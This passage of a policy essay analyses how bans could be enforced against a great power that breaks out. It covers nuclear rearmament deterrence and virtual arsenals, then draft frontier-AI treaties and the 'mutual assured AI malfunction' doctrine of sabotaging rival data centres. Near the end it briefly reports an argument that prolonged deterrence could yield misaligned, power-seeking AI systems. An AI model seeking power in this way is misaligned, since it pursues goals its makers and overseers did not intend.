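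The government of any country hosting the weapons could also seize them, and crews might refuse to fire on their own country. Spreading the bases across several countries and mixing nationalities within crews would reduce these risks, but would give more governments a chance to obstruct a launch.

Perkovich and Acton concluded that nuclear-armed states would accept an international force only if they trusted one another so completely that they had almost no use for nuclear weapons. Until then, the two expected each state to prefer a safeguard under its own control, such as keeping the materials, plants and people needed to rebuild its weapons.

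## Rearmament as the answer to a great power that breaks out

Jonathan Schell thought rebuilding nuclear weapons might be the only way to stop the strongest violators. In his chapter for Perkovich and Acton's volume, he found it curious that the Adelphi Paper called agreement among the great powers essential but never considered a breakout by one of them. If Russia broke the ban, he wrote, no country could do anything to stop it "except, of course, return to nuclear armament". Pan Zhenqiang raised the same problem about the United States. He thought other states could cope with a breakout by a country that had never had nuclear weapons, but wondered who would impose sanctions on Washington or use force against it. He expected the greatest uncertainty about enforcement to come from the United States and Russia, which would have the most material for rebuilding nuclear weapons.

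Perkovich and Acton conceded the point in their closing essay, and the Carnegie Endowment republished the concession in 2010. Earlier they had noted only that smaller states would hesitate to punish a great power, and they now agreed that the problem deserved more thought. They wrote that a government giving up its own deterrent or an ally's would need to know that reliable means existed to deter or defeat a larger adversary, but they did not name any. They considered the hope that great powers would have little reason to cheat because their conventional forces would protect them. This would hold only if the United States, Russia and China each believed that its conventional forces were sufficient, and a government that lost this confidence in a crisis might start to test the limits of the ban.

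Enforcement against a great power that breaks out depends on the other great powers' ability to rearm, because other methods offer little help. A permanent member of the Security Council can veto action against itself, Russia has lived with heavy sanctions since 2022, and an international nuclear force like Speed's would have to deter a country that could soon build a larger arsenal.

### How rivals answered earlier breaches

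The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972. Within two years it had set up Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian pharmaceutical business and became part of the largest germ-weapons programme in history. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The United States demanded an explanation the following year, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The convention lets any party complain to the Security Council, but no government did so, and the Soviet Union could have vetoed any action.

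Better evidence came from Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist who defected to Britain in 1989. Britain and the United States protested privately. In 1992, twenty years after the treaty was signed, President Yeltsin admitted that the programme had continued and promised to end it. An agreement that September led to visits to some civilian sites, but the talks petered out in the mid-1990s without giving visitors access to Russia's military laboratories. The United States spent more on defences against germ weapons but did not start making them again. It still says that Russia has an offensive programme.

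The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. In 2013 the United States told Russia it suspected that a new Russian cruise missile violated the treaty, and in July 2014 it publicly declared a violation. Russia denied this and accused the United States of violations too, including missile-defence launchers in Romania that Russia said could fire cruise missiles.

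For more than three years Washington tried to talk Russia back into compliance with the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty. In December 2017 the Trump administration announced research, which the treaty allowed, on an American missile of the same class, and restricted exports to two Russian companies. Russia kept deploying its missile. The United States gave notice in February 2019 and left the treaty on 2 August, five years after it had publicly accused Russia. Sixteen days later it tested a ground-launched cruise missile that the treaty would have banned.

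In both cases the United States protested, hedged or withdrew from the treaty. It could safely take its time because it had nuclear weapons to deter a biological attack, and ships and aircraft to carry the missiles it could not base on land. A disarmed United States facing a nuclear breakout would have neither advantage. Perkovich and Acton wrote that governments would have to overcome this history before they could trust a ban. They included the American withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, although that, unlike the Soviet programme, was lawful.

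### Reciprocity as enforcement

When the United States left the INF Treaty and tested its own missile, it was practising a simple form of reciprocity, in which each party complies with a ban because the others would stop complying if it cheated. Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allows for this by letting any party suspend its own obligations if another party's serious breach radically changes the position of all the others. The International Law Commission, which drafted the article, had disarmament treaties in mind.

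Reciprocal rearmament requires no Security Council vote or coalition. The government making the decision is itself in danger, so it has less reason to delay than a distant state with trade to lose. In the earlier model, this should raise *q*, the chance of a timely response.

Poison gas is the best historical test. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned its use in war, but many governments, including the British and French, reserved the right to use gas against an enemy that used it first. Britain and Germany both had large stocks in the Second World War and did not use them against each other, even when they were losing. Fear of retaliation was an important reason, though not the only one. Italy used mustard gas in Ethiopia in 1935 and 1936, and Japan used gas in China, both against enemies that could not retaliate with gas.

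The same would be true of a nuclear ban. Estonia could not answer a Russian breakout by building its own bomb, and would have to hope that the United States or another former nuclear power would rearm on its behalf. Retaliating in kind would also be harder in a disarmed world than it was with gas, because in 1940 both sides already had gas shells.

Rearmament would also deter some great powers better than others. If others respond by rearming, *L*, the violator's loss in the model, is how much worse off it is among nuclear-armed rivals than under the ban. The United States might lose a great deal, because it would have the world's strongest conventional forces under a ban and nuclear-armed rivals would cancel much of that strength. Russia, which uses nuclear weapons to make up for weaker conventional forces, might lose very little. If it preferred a world where everyone had nuclear weapons,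 *L* would be negative, and cheating would have a positive expected value however good the inspections and however quick the response. Limits on conventional forces might do more to keep such a state in the treaty than any threat to rearm.

### Weaponless deterrence

Schell worked out a version of reciprocity in *The Abolition* (1984), which he called weaponless deterrence. The nuclear powers would destroy their warheads but keep bomb material, production plants and trained workers ready to build new ones within weeks. If one state broke out, the others would rebuild and confront it. The factories of one country would deter those of another, much as missiles deter missiles now. Schell would also have restricted conventional forces to defensive roles and allowed defences against nuclear attack, so that a handful of secret warheads would be worth less.

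Specialists now call this a virtual arsenal. Perkovich and Acton distinguished it from a "surge capability", which would require less preparation but take months to produce weapons. They thought a virtual arsenal that could produce weapons within weeks might reassure a disarmed power's allies enough to keep them from seeking their own bombs, but were not sure a surge capability would.

Domestic politics would push governments to keep a plan for rebuilding their weapons. An opposition party could accuse any government that scrapped its last warheads without one of risking the country's safety, and weapons laboratories would lobby to keep their staff. South Africa, the only country to have eliminated an arsenal it built itself, did so in secret, without a public debate. Once one state kept such a plan, the others would do the same or refuse to finish disarming.

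Perkovich and Acton quote Ford, then an American official, who said in 2007 that the ability to rebuild nuclear weapons would have to be part of deterring breakout in a world without them. He added that American planning already used this ability as a hedge against technical surprises and political change. The hedge made it easier for Washington to reduce its stockpile. Pan drew a less hopeful conclusion from an American policy document of September 2008 that proposed relying more on a revived weapons industry and less on stored warheads. He thought this could produce deep cuts but would certainly not lead to abolition. Both readings are plausible, since a government that trusts its factories to produce new warheads needs fewer spares, whether or not it plans to keep the rest of its arsenal.

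In a 1962 *Foreign Affairs* essay on the role of deterrence in total disarmament, Thomas Schelling argued that a treaty can lengthen the time a country needs to rearm but cannot remove its ability to do so. A disarmed world would therefore be safe only if states were about equally ready to rearm, and if a state that fell behind could catch up without disaster. States would have to design this kind of stability, because destroying the weapons would not automatically produce it.

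Schelling (2009), in *A world without nuclear weapons?*, proposed to treat "having the bomb" as a matter of how many weapons a government could build and how soon. He had remarked in 1976 that Switzerland did not really have an army, but could have one tomorrow if it decided today. By this standard the great powers would still have the bomb after abolition. No country had nuclear weapons in 1939, and by 1945 one of the countries at war had invented, built and used them.

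He also doubted that inspectors could find every hidden reserve. He wrote that enough plutonium for a bomb would fit in the freezing compartment of his refrigerator, and that perhaps only a whistle-blower would reveal it. A responsible government would keep some material for an emergency and would have to assume that others had done the same. Old production records cannot resolve this doubt. Achilles Zaluar, a Brazilian contributor to Perkovich and Acton's volume, noted that the nuclear powers' accounts contain discrepancies equal to enough material for hundreds of weapons.

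Schelling accepted that former nuclear powers could deter one another by making it known that they would promptly answer any sign of rearmament. But he worried about what would happen if war came or seemed likely. Every government would then expect the others to start building weapons, and the winner of the race might bomb its enemy's laboratories and demand surrender, or order the enemy to admit teams to dismantle them. He concluded that it "would be a nervous world," with a dozen or so countries keeping plans for rapid rebuilding on permanent alert, along with plans to destroy everyone else's plants.

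### A race between two disarmed states

A simplified race shows when Schelling's fear is justified. Suppose that two former nuclear powers, A and B, can each finish a warhead eight weeks after deciding to, and another every week after that. A starts in secret. B notices after two weeks and starts the same day. A has its first warhead in week 8 and B in week 10, so A is the only nuclear power for two weeks. In general, the length of A's monopoly is:

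*B's delay in noticing + B's rebuilding time − A's rebuilding time*

| Situation | A rebuilds in | B notices after | B rebuilds in | A's first warhead | B's first warhead | Warheads A finishes before B's first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal readiness | 8 weeks | 2 weeks | 8 weeks | Week 8 | Week 10 | 2 |
| A has secretly kept parts ready | 4 weeks | 2 weeks | 8 weeks | Week 4 | Week 10 | 6 |
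| A hides its work for longer | 8 weeks | 6 weeks | 8 weeks | Week 8 | Week 14 | 6 |
| B is readier than A | 8 weeks | 2 weeks | 6 weeks | Week 8 | Week 8 | 0 |

Four weeks of secret preparation give state A the same advantage as four extra weeks without detection. Good inspections can therefore make up for some inequality in readiness, and a state that inspectors watch less closely needs to be readier than its rival.

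Whether B can tolerate being second depends on what A can do with its warheads before B has one. Suppose B could build weapons at five separate sites, A knows where they all are, and one warhead destroys one site. With equal readiness, A would have a two-week lead and could destroy two sites. B would keep working at the other three and have its own warhead in week 10, after which A would have to fear retaliation. With a four-week head start, A could destroy all five sites and have one warhead left, and B would never catch up. If B had put everything in one place, A would win even with the two-week lead. Equal rebuilding times therefore make the ban stable only if B has more sites than A could destroy before B's first warhead is ready.

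The same vulnerability can start a race that neither side wants. B may have evidence that A is cheating, such as missing scientists or unusual deliveries, without being sure. Suppose that B's loss, counting both money and danger, would be 10 if both sides rearmed and 100 if a nuclear-armed A destroyed its sites. If its sites could survive an attack, noticing the cheating late would mean a loss of 12. Assume also that B can still catch up if it starts rearming today, and that A would see this and rearm too, even if it had not been cheating.

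B loses 10 if it starts rearming today, whether or not A is guilty. It loses nothing by waiting if A is innocent. If B's sites are vulnerable, it loses 100 by waiting when A is guilty, so it should start as soon as it thinks the chance of guilt is above 10 per cent. If its sites can survive, it loses only 12 by waiting when A is guilty, so it should start only when the chance is above about 83 per cent.

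These figures are invented, but the size of the difference matters. If the sites are vulnerable, a modest suspicion is enough to justify rearming, and A can make the same calculation about B. Each would then read the other's precautions as proof of guilt. If the sites can survive an attack, both governments can wait for the inspectors to report. B would be slightly worse off if it rearmed second, but it would avoid starting a race by mistake.

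### Protecting the means to rebuild

Schell recognised that weaponless deterrence works only if no state can destroy another's weapons industry. He suggested that states could scatter their production facilities once rearmament began. But he also wanted intrusive inspections to confirm that nobody was using the facilities in peacetime. Perkovich and Acton pointed out that these inspections would reveal the facilities' locations. An enemy could then strike before the equipment had been moved.

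An attacker might not even need nuclear weapons. In 2025, Israeli and American aircraft badly damaged Iran's enrichment industry with conventional bombs. A great power could bomb a rival's virtual arsenal the same way on the first day of a race to rearm, while its own warheads were still weeks away. The United States has the greatest advantage in conventional strikes, which weakens the threat of rearmament against the state that would otherwise lose most from a return to nuclear rivalry. China or Russia would hesitate to depend on factories that American bombers might reach.

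Schelling described a related problem with some proposals to reduce the danger of accidental war by storing today's warheads away from their missiles. An enemy could disable the weapon by destroying the missile, the warhead or the means of bringing them together, and inspections would prevent the storage sites from being kept secret. A virtual arsenal has even more parts. A working bomb would need its metal core, its explosives, its technicians and a missile or aircraft to carry it, and losing any one of them could stop production.

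Governments could protect some of these parts by keeping bomb material and warhead components in deep tunnels, or by moving them among many identical shelters and letting inspectors count the stock without learning where it was on a given day. The Carter administration planned to hide 200 MX missiles among 4,600 shelters in the western desert in a similar way, but Ronald Reagan cancelled the scheme in 1981. Small components would be easier to move than large missiles, but nobody could move a plutonium plant. A virtual arsenal would therefore probably have to include finished bomb material, which would shorten the rebuilding time and bring the states that kept it closer to being nuclear powers.

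A virtual arsenal that could survive attack would need bunkers, guards, drills and secure communications, which would make it look more like a real one. Other states would suspect its owners of having already assembled a few weapons, and inspectors would struggle to prove that they had not.

### Instability and the people who would run it

Michael Quinlan, a British defence official who spent much of his career on nuclear policy, thought a world of virtual arsenals would be less stable than one in which a few states kept modest arsenals and gave them little political importance. Perkovich and Acton explain the danger with a crisis in which one state begins to rebuild to show its resolve. Schell valued virtual arsenals partly because they would give governments a flexible response to serious threats, but a government might use that option too readily, since a leader who would never fire a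 nuclear missile as a signal might well restart a weapons factory. An adversary, or a protector of the threatened state, would probably then race to rebuild too.

Some of Schelling's critics thought he exaggerated how much the winner of a rearmament race could gain. Bollfrass (2009) argued in *Freezer Burn, Part II* that Schelling relied too heavily on the idea that a handful of nuclear weapons would let a state rule the world, and so made the temptation to rebuild them in a crisis look irresistible. The criticism is right about conquest, since a few warheads would not let A occupy a country the size of Russia or the United States. It is less convincing about the race itself, because A would need only enough warheads to destroy B's sites.

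A later academic critic, whose article the Rising Powers Initiative summarised, argued that Schelling and the political scientist Kenneth Waltz framed the history of nuclear deterrence in ways that favoured it, and wrongly assumed that this history could safely guide predictions about very different situations. The objection has some force. Schelling compared the worst crises he could imagine in a disarmed world with more than six decades in which nobody had used nuclear weapons in war, but those decades included several false alarms that could have ended differently. A race to rebuild weapons would also leave governments weeks to negotiate, whereas leaders warned of a missile attack may have minutes.

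Müller did not think the extra time would be reassuring. If a government suspected that its rivals were always slightly closer to usable weapons, it would step up its own preparations, and they would respond. He wrote that the danger of a first strike might become greater than it had ever been during the Cold War. This is more plausible than it sounds, because both superpowers then had submarines that could survive an attack, whereas the factories needed to rearm could not be hidden at sea. Permanent readiness to rearm would also sustain the belief that the great powers could go to war at any time, which would make it harder to build the concert he wanted among them.

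Müller was equally worried about the people who would maintain a virtual arsenal. The scientists, engineers and officials would form an interest group, as they have in existing weapons complexes. They would ask for more money, warn that rivals were pulling ahead, and probably favour a return to real weapons. Governments would find it hard to ignore them, because few outsiders would know enough to judge how many weeks a rival needed to rebuild. In the race above, a false report that A had cut its rebuilding time from eight weeks to four would convince B that it could no longer risk being second.

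The arsenal-keepers might also lose their skills. Perkovich and Acton noted that weapons laboratories already struggle to recruit and retain good staff, and asked how long they could do so in a world that was giving up nuclear weapons. They drew on research by the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, who found that building a bomb depends partly on tacit knowledge, skills that people learn on the job and cannot fully write down. Even with computer-controlled tools, making warhead components requires expert machinists. If a generation of them died without training successors, the next would have to rediscover how to do the work.

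If all states lost their weapons-building skills at the same rate, inspectors and diplomats would have much longer to act before anyone built a bomb. But the loss would be dangerous if one state secretly kept its machinists in practice. That state might still be able to rebuild in eight weeks while its rival needed thirty, which would give it a 24-week monopoly even if the rival noticed within two weeks. A ban that let the skills fade would therefore need inspectors to monitor people as well as plants, which Perkovich and Acton thought would be hard without violating the privacy of former weapons workers.

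### States that never armed

Countries that had never built nuclear weapons would have reasons to object to virtual arsenals, which would preserve part of the power they wanted disarmament to remove. Many want disarmament because they resent the inequality of the present system. Some want it to make it harder for the United States to intervene abroad, and others hope it would make Russia and China less assertive towards their neighbours. Perkovich and Acton wrote that disarmament would hardly be irreversible if the former nuclear powers could rebuild their arsenals within weeks.

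They suggested that other states might accept virtual arsenals for a limited period, as one more step in the reduction from thousands of weapons to none. Müller would consider them only if they were temporary and came with a clear plan to dismantle them. It is not obvious when a great power would agree that the period had ended, because if its virtual arsenal had deterred breakout for ten years, that would look like a reason to keep it. Perkovich and Acton wanted the nuclear powers to start asking their laboratories which rebuilding capabilities each power could tolerate in the others, and how inspectors could confirm that nobody was making real weapons. They thought American research at the time concentrated too much on what would suit the United States alone.

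Zaluar considered some virtual capability unavoidable because, unless societies gave up industry for farming and herding, every advanced country would be able to build nuclear weapons, at least in theory. Many states without nuclear weapons already have this ability, and he thought it might have helped to stop some regional arms races early. He expected the former nuclear powers to have a smaller advantage than Perkovich and Acton supposed, because bombs like those used on Hiroshima and Nagasaki are old technology that Pakistan and North Korea have mastered and dozens of other countries could master. He also expected that advantage to shrink as the experts' tacit knowledge faded.

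He was also less alarmed by the prospect of a breakout. He thought other states would probably respond by rearming too, which would restore nuclear deterrence. Abolition would end some risks and create others, but he judged it less dangerous than continuing towards a world with many more nuclear powers.

If Zaluar is right, a breakout by Russia or the United States would end in something like the present situation, with several nuclear powers deterring one another. This is a useful answer to the claim that one cheat could rule a disarmed world. But he says little about the weeks before the others caught up, when a great power might have the only nuclear weapons and be able to strike its rivals' factories. Countries that had to rely on another state to rearm would be in the most danger during those weeks.

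Schelling thought the rivals might survive them by making a crash "rearmament agreement". Each side would build a small arsenal, just large enough to deter the other, while the inspectors who had verified disarmament checked that neither went further. In the example, A and B would agree in week 3 to stop at, say, ten warheads each, and A would delay its first until B was ready. A would have to give up its lead, which it might do if B's sites could survive an attack and the lead was worth little. Governments would be most likely to reach such an agreement if they had negotiated most of it in advance, but few leaders would want to present a treaty abolishing nuclear weapons together with a plan for rebuilding them.

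## What proposals for limiting frontier AI say about a violator

Some draft agreements on artificial intelligence come close to pairing a ban with a plan for its collapse, which few leaders would want to publish. One detailed draft treaty would let its members use military force against a violator's AI hardware.

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Deep AI restraint is a binding agreement among the leading AI states to stop developing such systems, or to hold development far below what is possible. Rules on testing models or reporting accidents are shallower, because every state can follow them and keep advancing. A government gains little by evading a testing rule, but if it secretly kept developing frontier AI after its rivals had stopped, it might gain a lead that they could never close. In the earlier model, the violator therefore gains much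 more from cheating under deep restraint, so the others need a better chance of stopping it in time.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

No agreement of this kind existed in late November 2026. The nearest thing to a negotiation began in September, during Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, when the two governments set up a dialogue on AI and a channel for warning each other of AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which commit the two sides only "to exchange views on risks and benefits". The announcements are nearly identical, but the U.S. one calls the talks the Super Intelligence Dialogue and the Chinese one calls them the China-U.S. AI Dialogue. President Trump uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, whereas researchers use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical AI far better than people at nearly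 every mental task.

US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the US and China to compare methods of testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

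Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quoted Bessent as saying they had agreed that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". According to Xinhua, Xi spoke more generally of ensuring that AI remains under human control. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported a broader agreement, but the phrase "minimum guardrails" does not appear in either man's remarks as Rediff reported them.

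Competition over chips continued around the summit. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times reported in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) that the US Commerce Department had restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers three days before the summit, and that two Chinese ministries objected. On 20 November, according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026), Trump said that the two countries could build safeguards together, and also that "Whoever wins SI wins".

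None of this obliges either state to limit the AI systems it develops, so there is no limit to enforce. The understanding about military decisions includes no known inspections or penalties, and the two governments have described it differently. The incident channel could help after an accident, because prompt reporting would make other governments less likely to mistake the accident for an attack. The channel would do little against a government that hides what it is doing.

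AP reported that Trump and six American technology firms signed a White House accord on 29 September. Under the accord, the firms would police themselves through internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, and no other state is a party to it.

### A draft treaty with two vetoes

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute believe that companies are on course to build superintelligence before anyone knows how to control it. Their paper, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), describes six stages by which governments might reach a real limit on frontier AI. The first two consist mainly of declarations, secure channels and voluntary disclosure, and the United States and China have taken a few of these steps. Negotiations over binding limits begin in the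 third stage. A treaty takes effect in the fourth, and the researchers have written a full text for it.

The draft would ban training any AI model with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Training with more than 10²² would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, so companies already exceed the limit. States would also have to keep large groups of AI chips in monitored facilities and stop research that makes AI more capable.

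The draft treats any unauthorised development above the limits as an attempt to build superintelligence. This would avoid the kind of dispute over intent that could delay action on an undeclared enrichment plant. A government could still deny that a training run took place, but it could not defend the run by claiming a harmless purpose.

Much of the evidence would come from the parties' own intelligence services. The United States and China would each run an independent verification effort, and a technical body would have to share everything it learned with both. Parties would also protect whistleblowers and offer them asylum. A party that suspected another could demand an explanation, and the accused would have five days to respond, half the time the Chemical Weapons Convention allows. If the answer did not resolve the matter, the agreement's governing council could call for an inspection,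 and the accused would have to open the site within 24 hours. If the council agreed at once, inspectors could enter about a week after the complaint.

The council would at first have two members, the United States and China, and could approve an inspection only by consensus. If it found a violation, it could impose extra monitoring, demand the surrender of AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend the use of force. No clause requires an accused member to stand aside, so either country could refuse an inspection of its own sites and block a finding against itself. The inspected state would also have to approve the inspectors.

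Scher and colleagues write that their council emulates "the NPT's Board of Governors", by which they presumably mean the IAEA's. That board decides by majority, so their council is closer to a Security Council with two permanent members and no elected ones. They justify this design by arguing that no agreement would be viable without both countries and that a small body can change the rules quickly. Perkovich and Acton gave a similar reason for expecting the Security Council to keep its role under a nuclear ban.

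The arrangement is suited to dealing with a violator that is neither American nor Chinese. Scher and colleagues expect a coalition led by the two countries to bring other AI developers into the agreement or suppress their work. This is in effect a smaller version of Müller's great-power concert, and it has the same weakness when one of its members is the violator.

### Attack without a vote

The draft addresses a deadlocked council in Article XII, on what it calls Protective Actions. Any party with "credible evidence" that a state or other actor is working towards superintelligence in breach of the limits, or is about to, may act alone to sabotage the project by cyberattack, seize chips, or destroy AI hardware by military force. Except in an emergency, it should first try measures such as sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council. It must not use the action to take territory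 or change a government, and it must publish a statement of its targets and the conditions for stopping. The other parties promise not to treat such an action as aggression or retaliate against it. The council reviews the action afterwards.

This bypasses the two vetoes much as snapback bypassed the veto in the Security Council. If American intelligence found an unauthorised training run at a Chinese data centre, China could block an inspection and a formal finding, but it could not veto an American attack. The United States could block any finding that its attack was unjustified, so the review would restrain smaller parties far more than the two states best able to carry out an attack.

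The attacker alone would judge beforehand whether its evidence was credible. The United States and Britain believed their evidence about Iraq's weapons in 2003, and it was wrong. The promise not to retaliate covers only "measured" actions, so a government that had just lost a data centre could decide that the promise did not apply.

Scher and colleagues base the clause on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, and argue that the scale and speed of the threat may require pre-emptive action. Webster's test would allow this only if the danger left no time for deliberation. Parties might consent to such attacks when they joined, as African Union members consented to intervention against genocide, but the clause also covers states that never joined.

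Scher and colleagues deliberately state the threat of force, which similar agreements usually leave unspoken. They argue that a clear threat deters better, and that writing it down lets them set limits on its misuse. The argument is reasonable for a weak violator, but a written right to bomb Chinese or American data centres does not make either government more willing to start a war with the other.

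### Leaving the agreement

The draft treaty has no end date. A party could withdraw on the same grounds as under the NPT, but with twelve months' notice instead of three. During that year it would have to hand over its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment, or disable them permanently. A former member would remain open to attack if it worked towards superintelligence.

The duty to surrender equipment goes much further than Goldschmidt's proposals for states leaving the NPT, since the United States and China would have to give up machines they designed, built and paid for themselves. If one of them refused, the other parties could respond only with sanctions and Protective Actions. Scher and colleagues concede that it is hard to make barriers to withdrawal effective, and cite North Korea, which sanctions did not stop.

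They mention stronger options that they left out of the draft:

- American and Chinese officials could install switches in each other's chip clusters, so that either government could permanently shut down the other's.
- Manufacturers could build locks into new chips that need regular approval from several countries, which could stop giving it to a state that withdrew.
- Governments could move important AI infrastructure to third countries, which could confiscate or destroy it.

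The first two options differ in what happens if nobody acts. A switch leaves the violator's chips running until a rival decides to turn them off, and the rival may hesitate. A lock that needs renewal stops the chips unless the others approve, so delay hurts the violator, the same principle that snapback used.

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, found that some writers expect a violation to lead to sanctions or a referral to the Security Council, as under most treaties. Others imagine that the parties will hold keys to one another's AI infrastructure and can shut it down by withholding the keys. Finke assumed that nobody had built such a system, in which case great powers would face "only minor material factors" and would comply mainly to protect their reputations. Even that incentive depends on whether states with and without advanced AI still gain from trading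 with each other, which Finke considered uncertain.

Since 2022, Russia has lost much of its reputation and its best gas customer but has kept fighting, which suggests that the threat of such losses can be a weak restraint. A government that expected AI to give it a decisive advantage might accept similar losses more readily.

Finke's paper is mainly about how an agreement should end. It recommends a five-year term, during which a new organisation would work out when states could safely loosen the limits. If states could not agree on the organisation's conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it lapse. A state that wanted to resume development could wait for the term to end instead of cheating, although Finke warns that developers might use the time before expiry to prepare.

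A party could withdraw earlier, with four months' notice. Finke chose this period to give members time to stay ahead if a state outside the agreement acquired enough chips to catch up. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months. The short notice is less suitable when a member wants to break out, because Finke's assumed limit applies to the compute used for training. A member could therefore build a data centre during the four months and start training on the day it left. The paper does not cover how the other members should respond to a withdrawal they consider illegitimate.

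### Mutual assured AI malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang doubted that any treaty would hold without the threat of force. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation; Schmidt used to run Google; and Wang then headed Scale AI, a data company. They expected a voluntary halt to fail because armed forces want the AI abilities that would trigger it. Without verification, each side would also suspect the other of working in secret and carry on with its own work.

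They thought that rival states could deter one another without a treaty. The reasoning has four steps:

1. A state starts a project that could give it lasting dominance, for example by letting AI systems carry out AI research without people.
2. Its rivals conclude that they are in danger whether the project succeeds or fails. If the state controls the result, it can dominate them, and if it loses control, the AI may threaten everyone.
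3. They disrupt the project, from covert interference with training runs up to physical attacks on data centres.
4. Because governments expect this, none of them starts such a project.

The three call this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and claim that it already describes the position of the AI superpowers.

MAIM would enforce a limit without inspectors, a vote or a treaty that a violator could leave. It falls short of deep AI restraint because states could keep developing AI until a rival felt threatened, and nobody has said where that point lies. Hendrycks and colleagues partly acknowledge this. They class preparing cyberattacks on data centres as a manageable technical task, but list defining the thresholds, signalling intent and watching rival projects among the "wicked" problems, which have no clear solution.

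The nuclear comparison is also weaker than the name suggests. A country that starts a nuclear war can expect to be destroyed, whereas a country that bids for AI dominance would lose only a project. That loss is close to what Iklé called a restorative measure.

In the earlier model, suppose that a state values dominance at 100 and would lose 10 if its project were wrecked. To deter the state, others must stop the project with a probability above 100/110, or about 0.91. If they detect nine projects in ten and wreck every one they detect, the probability is 0.9, and the attempt still has a slightly positive expected value. These numbers are invented, but sabotage would have to succeed almost every time to deter a state that saw so much to gain.

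A government that feared losing control of its own AI could see less to gain from breaking a limit. Hendrycks and colleagues think a state would probably lose control if it let AI research run at full speed without people. But they also expect leaders to accept a double-digit percentage chance of this rather than fall behind. A government willing to take that risk would be hard to deter with the threat of losing a data centre.

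### Whether rivals could see it, stop it and avoid a war

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) works only if rivals notice a project in time. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that satellites could easily observe a giant American project in the desert. Satellites show the buildings and the power supply, but not whether the computers inside are serving customers or training a new system. Scher and colleagues think a determined intelligence service would probably notice a large secret effort, but that a small one might involve only a few researchers and ordinary hardware. The compute needed for a given ability has also been falling about threefold a year.

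*Against racing to AGI* (2025) discusses deterrence as an alternative to an AI race and concludes that a deterrence regime is likely to be temporary because hardware and algorithms will probably keep improving. This is a serious weakness in MAIM, though it affects every limit based on compute, including the one in the draft treaty.

An attack on a data centre would also achieve much less after training than before it, because a finished model is a file that its owner can copy to other sites. Bombing an enrichment plant likewise does not destroy uranium that has already left. Stuxnet, a computer worm reportedly built by the United States and Israel, wrecked many of Iran's centrifuges around 2010, but Iran later enriched uranium to 60 per cent. Data centres are larger and more fragile than centrifuge halls under a mountain, so Hendrycks and colleagues are probably right that they are easier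 to damage. But a state that expected attacks could harden them or spread the work over many sites.

The most serious objection to deterrence by sabotage is the risk of escalation. *Against racing to AGI* argues that such deterrence works only if the relevant decision-makers already believe in it, and some will always be unaware of it. A government that did not recognise an attack on its data centres as a limited response might treat it as the start of a war, possibly a nuclear one. The paper adds that an unrestrained race would also raise the risk of escalation, so this objection does not show that racing is safer.

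Hendrycks and colleagues propose that governments make clear in advance which steps they would take and in what order, build data centres far from cities, and let rivals see some of what happens inside them. Each measure would reduce the chance of a misunderstanding, but the last two would also make a data centre easier to find and attack. Inspections raised the same problem for Schell's weapons plants, but those plants were the means of retaliation. Under MAIM the data centres are only the targets and other forces carry out the threat, so exposure helps to keep the peace as long as both sides remain exposed. A state that found a way to protect its data centres would escape the threat while its rival remained subject to it.

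Another objection applies even if deterrence lasts. *Against racing to AGI* reports an argument that years of stable deterrence could make AI systems more likely to be misaligned, meaning they pursue goals their makers did not intend. To stay competitive, each state would want systems that strongly favour it and police its rivals, and such systems might be more inclined to seek power. This argument is speculative, but a treaty banning the systems would avoid the risk.

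### What the proposals take from nuclear history

| Proposal | Trigger | Who decides | Penalty | If the violator is a leading power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues, council | Finding of a violation | United States and China, by consensus | Extra monitoring, surrender of hardware, sanctions, or a recommendation to use force | The United States or China can block the finding |
| Scher and colleagues, Protective Actions | Credible evidence of work towards superintelligence | Any party, alone | Sabotage, seizure or military attack | Same rule, but few parties could act on it |
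| Finke | Breach of a compute limit | Not specified | Possibly sanctions or a referral to the Security Council | Mainly damage to its reputation |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | A bid for AI dominance, without an agreed threshold | Each rival, alone | Sabotage, up to attacks on data centres | The case the threat is meant for |

All three papers draw on nuclear history, for different purposes. Finke uses the NPT and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty to show how withdrawal clauses cause disputes, and would omit such a clause if no state outside the agreement could build frontier AI. Hendrycks and colleagues take their theory of deterrence from the Cold War and mention the Baruch Plan only as a forerunner of proposals for an international AI consortium.

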